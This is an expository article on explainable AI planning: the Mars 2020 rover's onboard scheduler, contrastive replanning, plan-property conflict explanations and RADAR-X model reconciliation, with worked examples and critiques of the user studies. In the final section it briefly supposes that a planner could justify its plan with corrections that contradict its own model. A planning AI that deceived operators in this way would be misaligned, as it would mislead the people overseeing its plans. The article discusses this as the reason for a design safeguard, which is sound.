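Crosscheck had less to explain at first. In March 2021, Copilot's daily job was to schedule wake-ups, sleep and heating, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). The mission later gave it more freedom over the activities themselves. In a JPL talk, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) still list Crosscheck as the tool for finding out why an activity could not fit. They do not say how often operators use it or whether the operators'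 changes have improved.

### When the rover makes its own schedule

Until October 2023, Perseverance, like earlier Mars rovers, carried out its activities at times set in advance by operators on Earth. They allowed extra time for each activity in case it ran long. On Curiosity, the rover that landed in 2012, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, and much of the spare time went unused.

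On 5 October 2023 the mission handed control to the Onboard Planner, which runs the greedy scheduler on the rover itself. The mission calls the whole system, including the ground tools, Simple Planner. Operators now send a file of activities with their permitted times and other constraints, and the rover decides when to run each one.

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the two programs involved, a scheduler that builds the schedule and a plan controller that carries it out. The controller can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if its equipment is still too cold. If the delay grows too long, the controller rejects the activity and the scheduler tries to find another time for it. The scheduler also runs again when the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or one ends much earlier or later than expected. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*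 (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between five and 55 scheduler runs per sol, with an average of about 16.

The schedule that operators approve is therefore a forecast, and so is any explanation of it. Crosscheck can show why Copilot scheduled an activity, but the rover may still drop it if an earlier one overruns. Operators check what is likely to happen by running the plan through a simulator built from the rover's real software, although the simulator has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the team first considered simulating the many ways a sol could unfold, but decided to simulate the most likely one and react to real problems, because the constraints usually leave the rover few ways to rearrange the day.

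Hazelrig and colleagues warn that operators who expect the rover to find clever ways to reduce heating or time awake may be surprised by how "dumb" it is. Nine times out of ten, the rover starts an activity as early as its window allows, even if waiting would save energy. The team taught operators to expect this and built a ground tool that looks for energy savings within the windows operators set.

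Other behaviour is harder to predict. The onboard software works around limits in the rover's heating system in ways that users can't see. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover can therefore seem to disobey the laws of physics. At the time of their talk, the mission also had three power models that it had not reconciled.

The ground power model is too conservative, so an energy shortage that Crosscheck displays may exist only in the model. Operators can mark an activity as optional, meaning the rover should run it only if it has time and energy to spare. The ground model leaves these activities out of its energy budget. Hazelrig and colleagues found that they tend to run even when the model would have ruled them out for lack of energy.

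Once the rover has sent back its data, engineers can find out what it did and why. One tool updates the plan with the times activities actually ran. Another reruns the onboard scheduling code from the conditions the rover recorded and reproduces each step, which gives engineers a faithful explanation of the rover's decisions.

### What operators can settle in advance

Operators cannot step in during the sol, so they have to put their intentions into the plan file. The simplest control is an activity's time window. With a wide window, the rover can choose when to start the activity, while the narrowest possible window allows only one start time.

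Dependencies control the order of activities and what happens when one fails. Parjan and Gaines tested a chain of four activities, A to D, in which B ran so long that C no longer had time to start. The rover dropped D as well if D required C to have finished, but went ahead with D if D required C either to have finished or to be missing from the schedule. The right rule depends on the activity. Pictures of the view after a drive make no sense without the drive, but a weather reading should probably go ahead anyway.

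Operators can also protect an important activity from delays. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives the example of a drive that comes after a set of images and must start by a certain time. If the images take too long, the rover could miss its last chance to drive. The operator can set a cutoff at which the rover stops taking images and gets ready to drive.

The ground software adds some constraints automatically. If an activity needs heating and has less than 15 minutes of slack, a cold morning could delay it past its window. COCPIT therefore adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier, which makes the rover wake up and start heating sooner. This uses more energy, but operators don't have to learn the details of the heating software, which Hazelrig and colleagues had found very difficult to teach. Operators can override some automatic settings, as they did for a camera on the SuperCam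 instrument while waiting for the automation to be updated.

### How the team earned trust

Connell and colleagues say that winning agreement and trust was often harder than writing the software. The effort to win them began with tests. Parjan and Gaines report that checking the first release against 154 requirements uncovered 57 anomalies. The team resolved each with a software fix or a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. It also adapted real plans from sols 100 to 600 to see how the Onboard Planner would have handled them.

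The mission then gave the planner control of the rover in small steps. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first trial of about half an hour, using only dummy activities. By the third trial, the planner controlled the rover for a whole sol of real work. More than 150 staff attended training, and for about six months the mission kept a specialist available to interpret the planner's behaviour.

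At first the team limited the planner with automatic constraints that kept activities in their original order and restricted how far they could shift. The rover could still save time and energy. The second release, complete by May 2024, allowed reordering and optional activities. The team also told scientists that they would still decide what their activities included and when they could happen.

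Staff agreed in advance on reasons to return to the old method, including planning shifts that stayed at eight hours or more and any sign of trouble with the heating. The mission has gone back only in special circumstances, such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocks contact with Mars.

According to Waldram, operators came to trust the scheduler once they were used to the constraints, developers had checked that the ground tools encoded them correctly, and the savings had begun to appear. Crosscheck may have helped operators get used to the constraints, but Waldram does not credit it. The scheduler's good record on Mars seems to have mattered more than explanations, although nobody has tested their effects separately.

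### Results so far

By December 2025, the Onboard Planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols, according to a conference abstract also titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). The plans covered over 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year. Some observations also improved. For example, the rover recorded an optional movie of dust devils two hours earlier than planned, which happened to be a better time to look for them. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that operators had planned directly.

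Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a paper's finding that the Onboard Planner had raised science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. These findings come largely from people who built or run the system, but they are consistent with how it works, since the rover can now use time and energy that operators once held in reserve. They cover the planner as a whole, so they can't show how much Crosscheck contributed.

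Planning on the ground has become faster too. Hazelrig and colleagues report that making a one-sol plan took under six hours on average in March 2025, about an hour less than when the Onboard Planner took over. The mission's original goal was five hours.

Failures have been rare. Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports related to Simple Planner by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission, and staff caught most of the problems on the ground. Gaines found that, in the first year, the mission lost activities in two anomalies involving flaws in the onboard software. In one, an activity was left out of the schedule, partly because of the software. In the other, the rover rejected an entire plan file.

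## Contrastive questions: replanning to answer "why this rather than that?"

Crosscheck can show an operator why an activity did not fit, but not what the schedule would look like with that activity in it. To find out, the operator has to change the constraints and rerun the scheduler. Krarup and colleagues turned this kind of rerun into a general method for answering contrastive questions. The software adds the operator's alternative, or foil, as a constraint, plans again and displays the two plans side by side. The operator can then accept either plan or ask another question.

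### An inspection mission

Suppose that a vehicle has to leave its dock, inspect three sites for 10 minutes each and return. Its battery lasts 100 minutes, and it must reach site A by minute 25. The travel times in minutes are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| A | – | 24 | 12 |
| B | 24 | – | 15 |

The planner proposes the order A, C, B. The vehicle reaches A at minute 10, and the whole trip takes 87 minutes, 57 of travel and 30 of inspection. The operator expected the vehicle to inspect B before C and asks why it doesn't.

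Three orders put B before C, and none of them works:

| Order | Total minutes | Reaches A at minute | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 101 | 10 | Battery |
| B, C, A | 87 | 67 | Deadline at A |
| B, A, C | 108 | 54 | Both |

If the operator insists on B before C, the battery limit and the deadline form a minimal conflict, so relaxing either one is enough. One more minute of battery would allow the order A, B, C, and moving the deadline to minute 67 would allow the order B, C, A.

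The operator can use these numbers to decide what to do next. The 100-minute limit may include a safety margin, in which case one extra minute could be acceptable. A 42-minute delay in reaching A might defeat the purpose of the inspection. The planner has no information about either, so the operator has to judge.

Krarup and colleagues' method only adds constraints, so by itself it would give just part of this answer, that the planner had found no plan with B before C. To find the minimal conflict, the software also has to remove the battery limit and the deadline one at a time and plan again each time.

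### Which questions people ask

Krarup and colleagues decided which constraints to support by collecting questions from 15 people with no background in planning. They paid each person £10 to watch three short animations of plans being carried out. The animations showed a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aircraft delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation until they ran out of questions.

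They asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The researchers sorted 151 of the 168, or 89.9%, into seven contrastive types:

| Question | Constraint to add | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Leave it out | 75 |
| Why do this now, rather than that? | Do the other action at this point | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | Include it | 17 |
| Why does this come before (or after) that? | Reverse the order | 10 |
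| Why does this happen outside a certain period? | Allow it only within that period | 6 |
| Why does this happen now, rather than a certain time earlier or later? | Move it by at least that much | 6 |
| Why does this not happen within a certain period? | Include it within that period | 2 |

The other 17 included "what" and "how" questions and a few about the animations themselves, such as why a pink square had turned green.

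The 89.9% figure depends on a broad definition of "contrastive". When a participant asked why something happened without naming an alternative, the researchers read the question as asking why it happened rather than not. Only 35 questions named a different action that the participant had expected. An operator who asks why a robot is driving to shelf 2 may not want to see a plan that avoids shelf 2.

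The participants were also watching plans they were not responsible for. Only 14 of their questions concerned the time of an action, whereas MAPGEN's operators most needed explanations of timing problems. The seven types therefore cover the questions that came up in the study, but the counts are a poor guide to what operators will ask.

### How a question becomes a constraint

Let Π be the original planning problem and φ the operator's constraint, such as "B before C". Krarup and colleagues write the restricted problem as Π × φ. They define it so that every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ:

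Plans(Π × φ) ⊆ {π ∈ Plans(Π) : π satisfies φ}

This relation ensures that any alternative the operator sees also solves the original problem. The planner cannot, for example, put B before C by skipping the inspection of A. But the restricted problem may leave out some plans that satisfy φ, so a poor translation of the question can hide good alternatives.

Most planners have no direct way to accept a request such as "B before C". The software therefore rewrites the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can only produce plans that comply, a step that researchers call compilation. In the inspection mission, it would work like this:

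1. The software adds a new fact, "B is done", which is false at the start.
2. It makes a copy of the action "inspect B" that also makes this fact true.
3. It makes a copy of "inspect C" that cannot begin until the fact is true.
4. It blocks the two original actions. For each one, it adds a fact that is true at the start and must still be true at the end, and makes the original action delete that fact. A plan that uses an original action can then never reach all its goals.

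If inspect B′ and inspect C′ are the copies, the second and third steps are:

add(inspect B′) = add(inspect B) ∪ {B is done}

pre(inspect C′) = pre(inspect C) ∪ {B is done}

The planner solves this problem like any other. The software then restores the copied actions' original names and uses VAL, the plan checker, to test the plan against the original problem. The plan should pass, because the rewriting only adds requirements and bookkeeping facts and gives the vehicle no new abilities.

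A plan can satisfy the constraint without answering the operator's question. In the paper's main example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets around a warehouse, and the original plan takes 20 minutes. An operator asks why Jerry delivers pallet 1 before pallet 2. The planner returns a 27.5-minute plan in which Tom delivers pallet 1. Jerry no longer makes the two deliveries in the original order, but the operator still doesn't know what would happen if Jerry delivered pallet 2 and then pallet 1. To find out, the operator has to ask another question, with a constraint that Jerry must make both deliveries.

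### Explanation as a separate service

In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) propose building this process as a separate program around an organisation's existing planner. They argue that people who authorise expensive or dangerous work, such as drilling an oil well, would not accept an explanation from a planner or planning model other than their own. The program sends the restricted problem to the existing planner and checks the new plan against the existing model. It then shows which actions were kept, removed or added, and how the cost changed.

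Operators choose a question type from a form and fill in the actions. Cashmore and colleagues consider it a significant research challenge to translate free speech or text into one of these types.

The operator can then question the new plan, with each question adding to the constraints. The software keeps every version, so the operator can return to an earlier one and try a different question. This is useful because the first question often fails to capture what the operator had in mind.

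In the warehouse, for example, Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and an operator asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. In the planner's first alternative, Tom picks up the pallet, immediately puts it back down and carries on much as before, which takes 23.5 minutes. The operator then adds that Tom must deliver the pallet, and the planner finds a plan that takes 21.5 minutes. An operator who stopped after the first answer would have thought that picking up the pallet added 3.5 minutes to the original plan, when it needed to add only 1.5.

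Krarup and colleagues tried to rule out such pointless actions. Their software can track everything that follows from the operator's chosen action and require at least one goal to depend on it. When they tested this with a request for Tom to prepare shelf 4, the planner had Tom put a pallet down on that shelf and pick it up again on the way to its destination. The plan took 29 minutes, and the goal depended on shelf 4 only because of this unnecessary stop.

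An early version of the paper calls this back-and-forth "plan negotiation". In the journal version, Krarup and colleagues call it "plan exploration", which is a better description because the constraints apply only to the current problem and the planner learns nothing from the exchange.

### Whether the comparison helped

The paper's second user study had 20 volunteers, including students, engineers and software developers. The researchers divided them at random into two groups of ten and asked them to imagine working in the warehouse. Both groups could ask questions and see the original and alternative plans side by side. For one group, the software also highlighted the differences in colour and emphasised the costs.

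People who had the highlighting were more satisfied with the explanations, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group. They asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer with the tool.

Participants liked the highlighting, but the study cannot show how much replanning helped, because both groups had it. The researchers report a p-value of about one in ten million, but they seem to have counted each participant's ratings of several statements as independent observations. They measured how satisfied participants felt, not whether participants could predict the planner's behaviour or choose a better plan.

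Several participants wanted more than a comparison. One asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and another wanted an argument for using one thing over anything else.

### When the alternative looks worse than it is

Suppose the inspection vehicle has a larger battery and no deadline at A. The operator again asks for B before C. The best answer is B, C, A, which is the original route in reverse and also takes 87 minutes. But a planner that stops at the first plan it finds might return B, A, C, which takes 108 minutes. The operator would then wrongly conclude that visiting B before C adds 21 minutes.

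The difference that the operator sees has three parts:

observed difference = true cost of the constraint + excess in the new plan − excess in the original plan

The "excess" is how much longer a plan takes than the best possible plan for the same problem. Adding a constraint cannot make the best possible plan shorter, because every plan for the restricted problem also solves the original one. If the alternative is shorter than the original plan, the original was therefore not the best possible. A longer alternative may mean that the constraint adds time, or only that the planner's second plan has more excess than its first.

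Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard problems involving space-station crews, crates in depots and lifts. The resulting constraints made some plans much shorter and others much longer. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans. The largest improvement shortened a depot plan from 256 to 171 units of time. A random question can't have targeted a weakness in the plan, so the planner must have missed a much better solution the first time. The largest increase added 2,541 units to a crew plan of 2,880, but the comparison alone doesn't show how much of that was unavoidable.

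The same thing happens with vehicles whose speed changes continuously. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* extends model restriction to hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous change. In its main example, a car has to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop within 50 units of time. The first plan took 32 units. When the planner had to make one action happen later to answer a question, it found a plan that took 18 units, with the same number of actions.

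The thesis adds questions that Krarup and colleagues did not cover, such as why the whole plan is not shorter or why it does not contain fewer actions. To answer the first, the software reruns the planner, requiring a shorter plan each time, until the planner fails to find one. This gives the operator a better plan to compare against, although the planner's failure does not prove that the last plan was the shortest possible.

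### When the planner finds no plan

The planner failed to answer 86 of the 840 random questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one problem. Krarup and colleagues had already replaced any questions that the planner could prove impossible, so it is unknown whether these 86 are possible.

The likely reasons differ. In the two smallest crew problems, all 20 requests to leave out an action failed. The original plan for the smallest had only 12 actions, and the crew probably needed most of them. In the hardest depot problem, 29 of 70 questions failed. The planner had needed 245 seconds to solve the original version and had six minutes for each question, so more time might well have helped. An operator would see the same result in both cases and cannot conclude from it that the alternative is impossible.

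The planner could often handle many constraints added one after another. In a further test, the team added up to 12 random constraints to each of 30 problems and allowed five minutes for each attempt. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints. When it failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than a gradual build-up.

Even a proof that no plan exists may apply to a narrower question than the operator asked. In the warehouse, an operator asks why Tom prepares a shelf at a certain moment instead of loading the waiting pallet. The software keeps the plan up to that moment, makes Tom load the pallet then, and replans the rest. No solution exists, because both robots are now carrying pallets and neither can prepare a shelf to put one on. But if the software only requires Tom to load the pallet at some point, the planner finds a 23.5-minute plan.

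Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, try to explain why an operator's suggestion is impossible. Their software leaves details out of the problem until the suggestion works, then looks for a step that every solution to the simpler problem needs. If restoring the details makes that step unreachable, the step can serve as the explanation. For the inspection vehicle, such a step might be returning to the dock before the battery runs out.

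Proving that no plan exists is harder in hybrid systems, because no algorithm can settle every such planning problem. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses dReach, a program that checks which states a system can reach. dReach loosens the conditions in the model slightly, by 0.01 in the thesis's tests, and checks whether the vehicle could reach its goal within a fixed number of steps. Any plan that works in the original model also works in the loosened one, so if the loosened model has no plan within that limit, the original has none either. A longer plan could still exist, and the proof does not show the operator why planning failed.

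### Consequences and reasons

Even an accurate comparison does not show why the planner chose the original route. With a larger battery and no deadline, the routes A, C, B and B, C, A are equally good. The planner may have chosen the first only because its search tried A first. If the operator asks about the order and the planner finds the reverse route, the comparison will show that neither route is better. The operator can then reasonably choose either order, although the comparison does not show that the planner's choice was arbitrary.

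The original mission allows a stronger answer, because A, C, B is the only one of the six possible site orders that meets both limits. Any planner that finds a valid plan must therefore choose it. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) reports that its method can answer this kind of question for much larger sets of plans, determining which actions occur in every plan and which occur in none without counting all the plans. Its tool, Planalyst, works on classical planning problems, which leave out durations, so it could not handle the inspection mission directly.

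### "What must I give up?"

An operator considering an alternative often wants to know what it would rule out. A single new plan is a poor guide, because it might lose five things the operator wanted when another plan for the same alternative would have lost only one.

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that analyzes all possible plans at once. People first list the properties they might want a plan to have. Some are mandatory, and the software finds every minimal conflict among the rest. The answer to "why doesn't the plan have this?" is "because you would have to give up that". *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues) explains that this answer describes what all the alternatives have in common, whereas Krarup and colleagues show a single alternative.

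Suppose that the 100-minute battery limit and all three inspections are mandatory. The operator would also like the vehicle to reach A by minute 25, inspect B before C, and inspect A last so that it finishes near the dock. There are two minimal conflicts:

- reaching A by minute 25 and inspecting B before C;
- reaching A by minute 25 and inspecting A last.

The other two wishes are compatible, because B, C, A satisfies both. To get a workable plan, the operator has to give up at least one wish from each conflict. They can drop the deadline alone, or keep it and drop the other two. Fouilhé and colleagues give the general rule that a minimal correction includes something from every minimal conflict and nothing unnecessary. Dropping the other two wishes therefore also counts as minimal, even though it gives up more wishes than dropping the deadline.

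The software can give three kinds of answer. If adding a property would make the plan lose others, it lists them. If the property is compatible with everything the operator has required, it reports this, and the operator can ask for the property. If no plan can meet all the operator's requirements, it lists the conflicts.

Operators do not have to score their preferences in advance. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, assume that such preferences are hard to elicit and to express in a formula. The software finds all the conflicts before the operator starts asking questions, which takes a lot of computation but lets it answer quickly. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, developed much faster algorithms and allowed more complex properties.

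The answers depend heavily on what people put on the list and what they make mandatory. In the example, the software would report that the operator has to give up either the deadline or B before C. It would not report that one extra minute of battery would allow both, because the battery limit was mandatory. The method also doesn't explain why two properties conflict.

### Testing conflict explanations

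Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether these explanations help people make better trade-offs. They recruited 100 people online for each of three planning tasks: a parent's busy afternoon, package delivery by truck, and data collection with a Mars rover. Many took part in more than one.

Participants chose which properties to insist on, saw the resulting plan and tried again, for up to 30 minutes. Each property was worth a fixed number of points, and they could earn up to £2.50 on top of their £5 fee for a high-scoring plan. Only half of the participants could ask questions about conflicts.

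The group with explanations had a higher average score in all three tasks, but the size of the advantage varied:

| Task | Minimal conflicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | Significant advantage throughout |
| Package delivery | 37 | Significant advantage from 15 minutes |
| Mars rover | 102 | No significant advantage overall |

In the rover task, people with explanations improved faster at first, but those without them caught up. By the end, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.88 for the mean). The advantage was larger among people who had already used the tool in another task, but it was not significant either. Eifler and colleagues think experience mattered more here because the task was more complex. If so, operators who use such a tool every day might benefit more than these participants did, but the study did not test that.

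This is better evidence than the warehouse study because it measures the plans that people chose and has a control group without explanations. One important weakness is that the researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question but had no equivalent test for the control group. People who ask questions may also try harder, which could account for some of the explanation group's advantage.

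The study also gave everyone a known score to maximise, whereas real operators have to work out what they want. It did not test whether explanations help people reject a bad plan.

The researchers asked people in the control group what explanations they would have liked. About 16% of the answers described conflicts between properties, which suggests that this kind of explanation comes naturally to people. Another 14% were questions about the planning model that a list of conflicts does not answer, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

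*Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, still in development, that also helps operators with the model. A "task-bot" helps them describe an underwater vehicle's mission, then explains the plan and helps them explore alternatives. The paper illustrates this with an example walkthrough.

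Help at that early stage could prevent errors that neither replanning nor conflict analysis would catch. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a correct planning model, and operators and planners often start from different assumptions. Suppose the model for the inspection mission allows 24 minutes for the journey from A to B, but it really takes 22. The order A, B, C then takes 99 minutes and meets both limits. The software would still report a conflict, and the operator might needlessly give up visiting B before C.

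## RADAR-X: when operator and planner assume different things

In the inspection mission, the software could report a conflict without showing the 24-minute travel time behind it, so an operator who knew the true figure had nothing specific to dispute. Model reconciliation explains plans by looking for such differences between the planner's assumptions and the operator's. The software keeps the planner's model and an estimate of the operator's model. When a plan looks wrong to the operator, the software searches for the smallest set of corrections to the operator's model that would make the plan look right.

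Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Their group later built it into RADAR-X, a prototype in which an operator can propose an alternative, find out why it fails and get a revised plan.

### A closed bridge

Suppose that a truck has to take supplies from a depot to a clinic, and that the planner has newer information about the roads than the operator:

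| Route | Minutes | Operator's map | Planner's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | Open | Closed |
| Valley road | 30 | Open | Flooded |
| Ring road | 35 | Open | Open |

The planner's map also shows that the filling station by the depot has shut, but the truck has a full tank.

The planner chooses the ring road, but the operator expected the bridge. The software could list all three differences, but the one about the filling station doesn't affect the route. If it mentioned only the bridge, the valley road would look like the best choice to the operator. The shortest full explanation is that the bridge is closed and the valley road is flooded.

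To state this precisely, let M<sub>P</sub> be the planner's model and M<sub>O</sub> the estimate of the operator's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan does not work there, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If π is the cheapest plan in M<sub>P</sub>, a set of corrections E explains it completely when

C(π, M<sub>O</sub> + E) = C\*(M<sub>O</sub> + E)

On the operator's map, the ring road always takes 35 minutes. The quickest route takes 20 minutes at first, 30 after the correction about the bridge, and 35 after both corrections, which makes the two sides of the equation equal. A "minimally complete explanation" is the smallest set of corrections that makes them equal. Every correction must agree with M<sub>P</sub>.

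The software starts from the operator's model, applies corrections one at a time and works out the optimal plan in each corrected model. This can be slow. In tests on block-stacking problems, the longest search took under 20 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. A quicker method reports only the differences that affect actions in the plan. For the truck it would report nothing, because the ring road is the same on both maps.

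A minimal explanation can stop working when the operator learns more about the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. An operator who doesn't see why the robot tucks its arm only needs to be told that it must do so before it moves. But if they later learn that the torso must be down too, they will expect a separate step for that, and the plan will look wrong again. The group therefore also defined a longer kind of explanation that holds up whatever else the operator learns about the model.

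Both kinds depend on finding the cheapest plan, which is a demanding requirement, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need it.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study that reuses the earlier title, tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission. First, 22 people explained a robot's route to a teammate whose map was out of date. When they could write at any length, most listed every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked them to be brief, most gave minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes, some comparing the costs of different routes.

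In the second part, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one or merely workable. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. But in this game the robot's map counted as correct and none of the routes would fail, so the study could not show whether the explanations help people notice a planner's mistake.

### Refuting a foil

RADAR-X extends RADAR, a system that Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) designed for a fire chief responding to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief builds the plan, and the software checks it, repairs it and suggests further actions. RADAR explains a suggestion by showing why it is better than every alternative, so its explanations can be long. In RADAR-X, the chief can name a foil, or specific alternative, and the software has to compare its suggestion only with that.

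Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues outlined the system in a short demonstration paper, *RADAR-X* (2021), and described it more fully in a 2022 paper of the same name. They developed it with naval and space missions in mind, but demonstrated it only on the Tempe fire.

In the demonstration, the chief wants to put out a small fire and expects the plan to include four actions:

1. Send small engines from one station.
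2. Send big engines from another.
3. Post on social media.
4. Address the media.

The planner's suggestion includes only the first and last of the four actions. The chief enters all four as a foil, which is a partial plan. A finished plan must contain these actions in this order but can include others.

The software then adds the foil as a constraint, much as Krarup and colleagues do, but adds it to the operator's model. If φ is the foil, the explanation is the smallest set of corrections E for which

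Plans((M<sub>O</sub> + E) × φ) = ∅

Once the operator accepts these corrections, no plan that contains the foil will work in their model. The answer can be shorter because it only has to rule out the foil. If the operator asks only why the truck doesn't take the bridge, one correction is enough, and the flood needn't be explained until they ask about the valley road.

The software told the fire chief that posting on social media removes a condition for addressing the media. That refutes the foil, but the foil also uses small and big engines together, which the planning model does not allow. A chief who dropped the media address and tried again would run into this second problem.

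The correction itself is questionable. Valmeekam and colleagues explain that the chief does not need to address journalists separately because they pick up news from social media. In the planning model, this advice becomes a limit, with "cannot" in place of "does not need to". A chief who wanted to answer journalists' questions in person would have a good reason to also address them separately, and would be wrong to accept the correction.

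If a foil is possible but has a higher plan cost than the suggested plan, RADAR-X shows the difference. The chief can then insist on the foil or ask for an explanation of the original plan. Valmeekam and colleagues allowed higher-cost plans because the chief may have preferences missing from the planning model.

RADAR-X needs an operator model in advance. It also assumes that the chief's model and the planner's match on the starting situation and the goals, and differ only on what actions require and do. It would therefore not cover a road closure that appeared only in the planner's model, although the general method does. The chief can ask questions aloud but has to use the actions' full names. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to translate more natural questions into a form a planner can handle.

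### Turning a foil into a new plan

Even an impossible foil may reveal something about what the operator wants. RADAR-X uses it to revise the plan in one of three ways.

The first is to look for the closest plan. The software makes every requested action optional, adds a large penalty for leaving one out, and finds the lowest-cost plan. In the demonstration, this plan kept two requested actions, the small engines and the media address, which were also in the original suggestion. The chief may have cared more about the other two, but the software had no information about that.

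Conflict sets let the chief make that choice. A conflict set is a minimal conflict among requested actions, meaning that they cannot all appear in one plan. The software finds these sets by checking subsets of the foil, starting with the smallest. It found two in the demonstration, one pairing the small engines with the big engines and the other pairing the social media post with the media address. The chief drops one action from each set, and the planner builds a plan around the remaining actions.

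The third strategy offers "plausible sets", the largest groups of requested actions that fit together. If two separate pairs of actions conflict, there are four such groups, and the chief picks one. With five separate pairs, the chief would have to read through 32 groups, whereas conflict sets would require only five choices.

The last two strategies slow down as the foil grows, because each extra action doubles the number of subsets. In the fire scenario, both took eight or nine seconds for a foil with one conflict and about 30 seconds for the foil with two. The explanation took 51 seconds. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this acceptable for missions where people deliberate over the final decision anyway.

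A conflict set also comes with no explanation of the conflict. If the chief still believes that both kinds of engine can go out together, having to choose between them will seem arbitrary. Valmeekam and colleagues planned to add explanations at this step.

Treating a foil as a preference is a guess, since an operator might suggest big engines only to check that the planner had considered them. The group did not test whether any of the three strategies led to plans that people wanted.

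### What the student studies measured

The RADAR-X user study covered only the explanations. Thirty-five students each chose a plan for a simple delivery problem and then saw the system's suggestion. The researchers had withheld two facts from the students, so the suggestion looked invalid. Students could accept it or ask for an explanation, and 32 asked. Of these, 20 asked why the system had chosen its plan over all others, and 12 asked why it had not chosen theirs.

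The first group received both missing facts at once. The second group received one fact, which ruled out their own plan, and could then ask for the other. 83% of those who got the facts in two steps accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who got them together.

This suggests that people may find information easier to absorb in stages, but it is weak evidence. The students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. The reported 42% of 20 people is not a whole number, so it is unclear whom the researchers counted. Accepting the plan was also the right decision only because the withheld facts were true, and a system with false facts could have scored just as well.

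The main study of RADAR's features used a sister system, iPass, because students are easier to recruit than fire chiefs. Grover and colleagues asked 56 students to plan a degree and gave different groups different kinds of help. Students who had both error checking and suggestions finished significantly faster than those who had neither. The two groups that had explanations opened them only 0.14 and 0.91 times per person on average, so the study can't show whether the explanations were useful.

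Grover and colleagues concluded that personalised explanations would need accurate models of the people using the system. Valmeekam and colleagues name a different requirement for operational use, a fully specified planning model of the task. They think naval and space missions already have such models. They also think explanations could start from an empty operator model, as explanations in iPass did. This avoids guessing what the operator knows, but a commander with 20 years' experience would have to read explanations of rules they already know.

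### Whose model should change?

The main objection to model reconciliation is that it treats every difference between the operator's model and the planner's as the operator's mistake. By definition, each correction has to agree with the planner's model. Suppose the bridge has reopened and the truck's operator has just heard this from a driver. The software would still give the bridge closure as the reason for taking the ring road. If the operator believed the software over the driver, they would replace a correct belief with a false one.

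The requirement does guard against deceptive explanations. Without it, as Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017, a planner could make its plan look good with corrections that its own model contradicts.

The corrections also have a more modest reading. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2024 book on the method, defines the operator's model as the operator's estimate of the planner's model, which can differ from what the operator believes about the world. On this reading, "the bridge is closed" means that the planner assumes it is closed, so an operator who knows it is open learns which assumption to fix. *Order Matters* (2020) likewise allows for an explanation to end in an error report about the robot's model.

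For this to help, the operator must be able to respond, and RADAR lets the chief approve or reject each correction separately. In one example, RADAR explains that the chief must alert the stations' own fire chiefs before deploying rescuers or big engines. The chief accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the big engines, and RADAR replans without the rule about big engines.

A veto works only on differences the software has found. If both maps show the ring road open but a landslide has blocked it, the software finds no difference, and the explanation will not mention the road.

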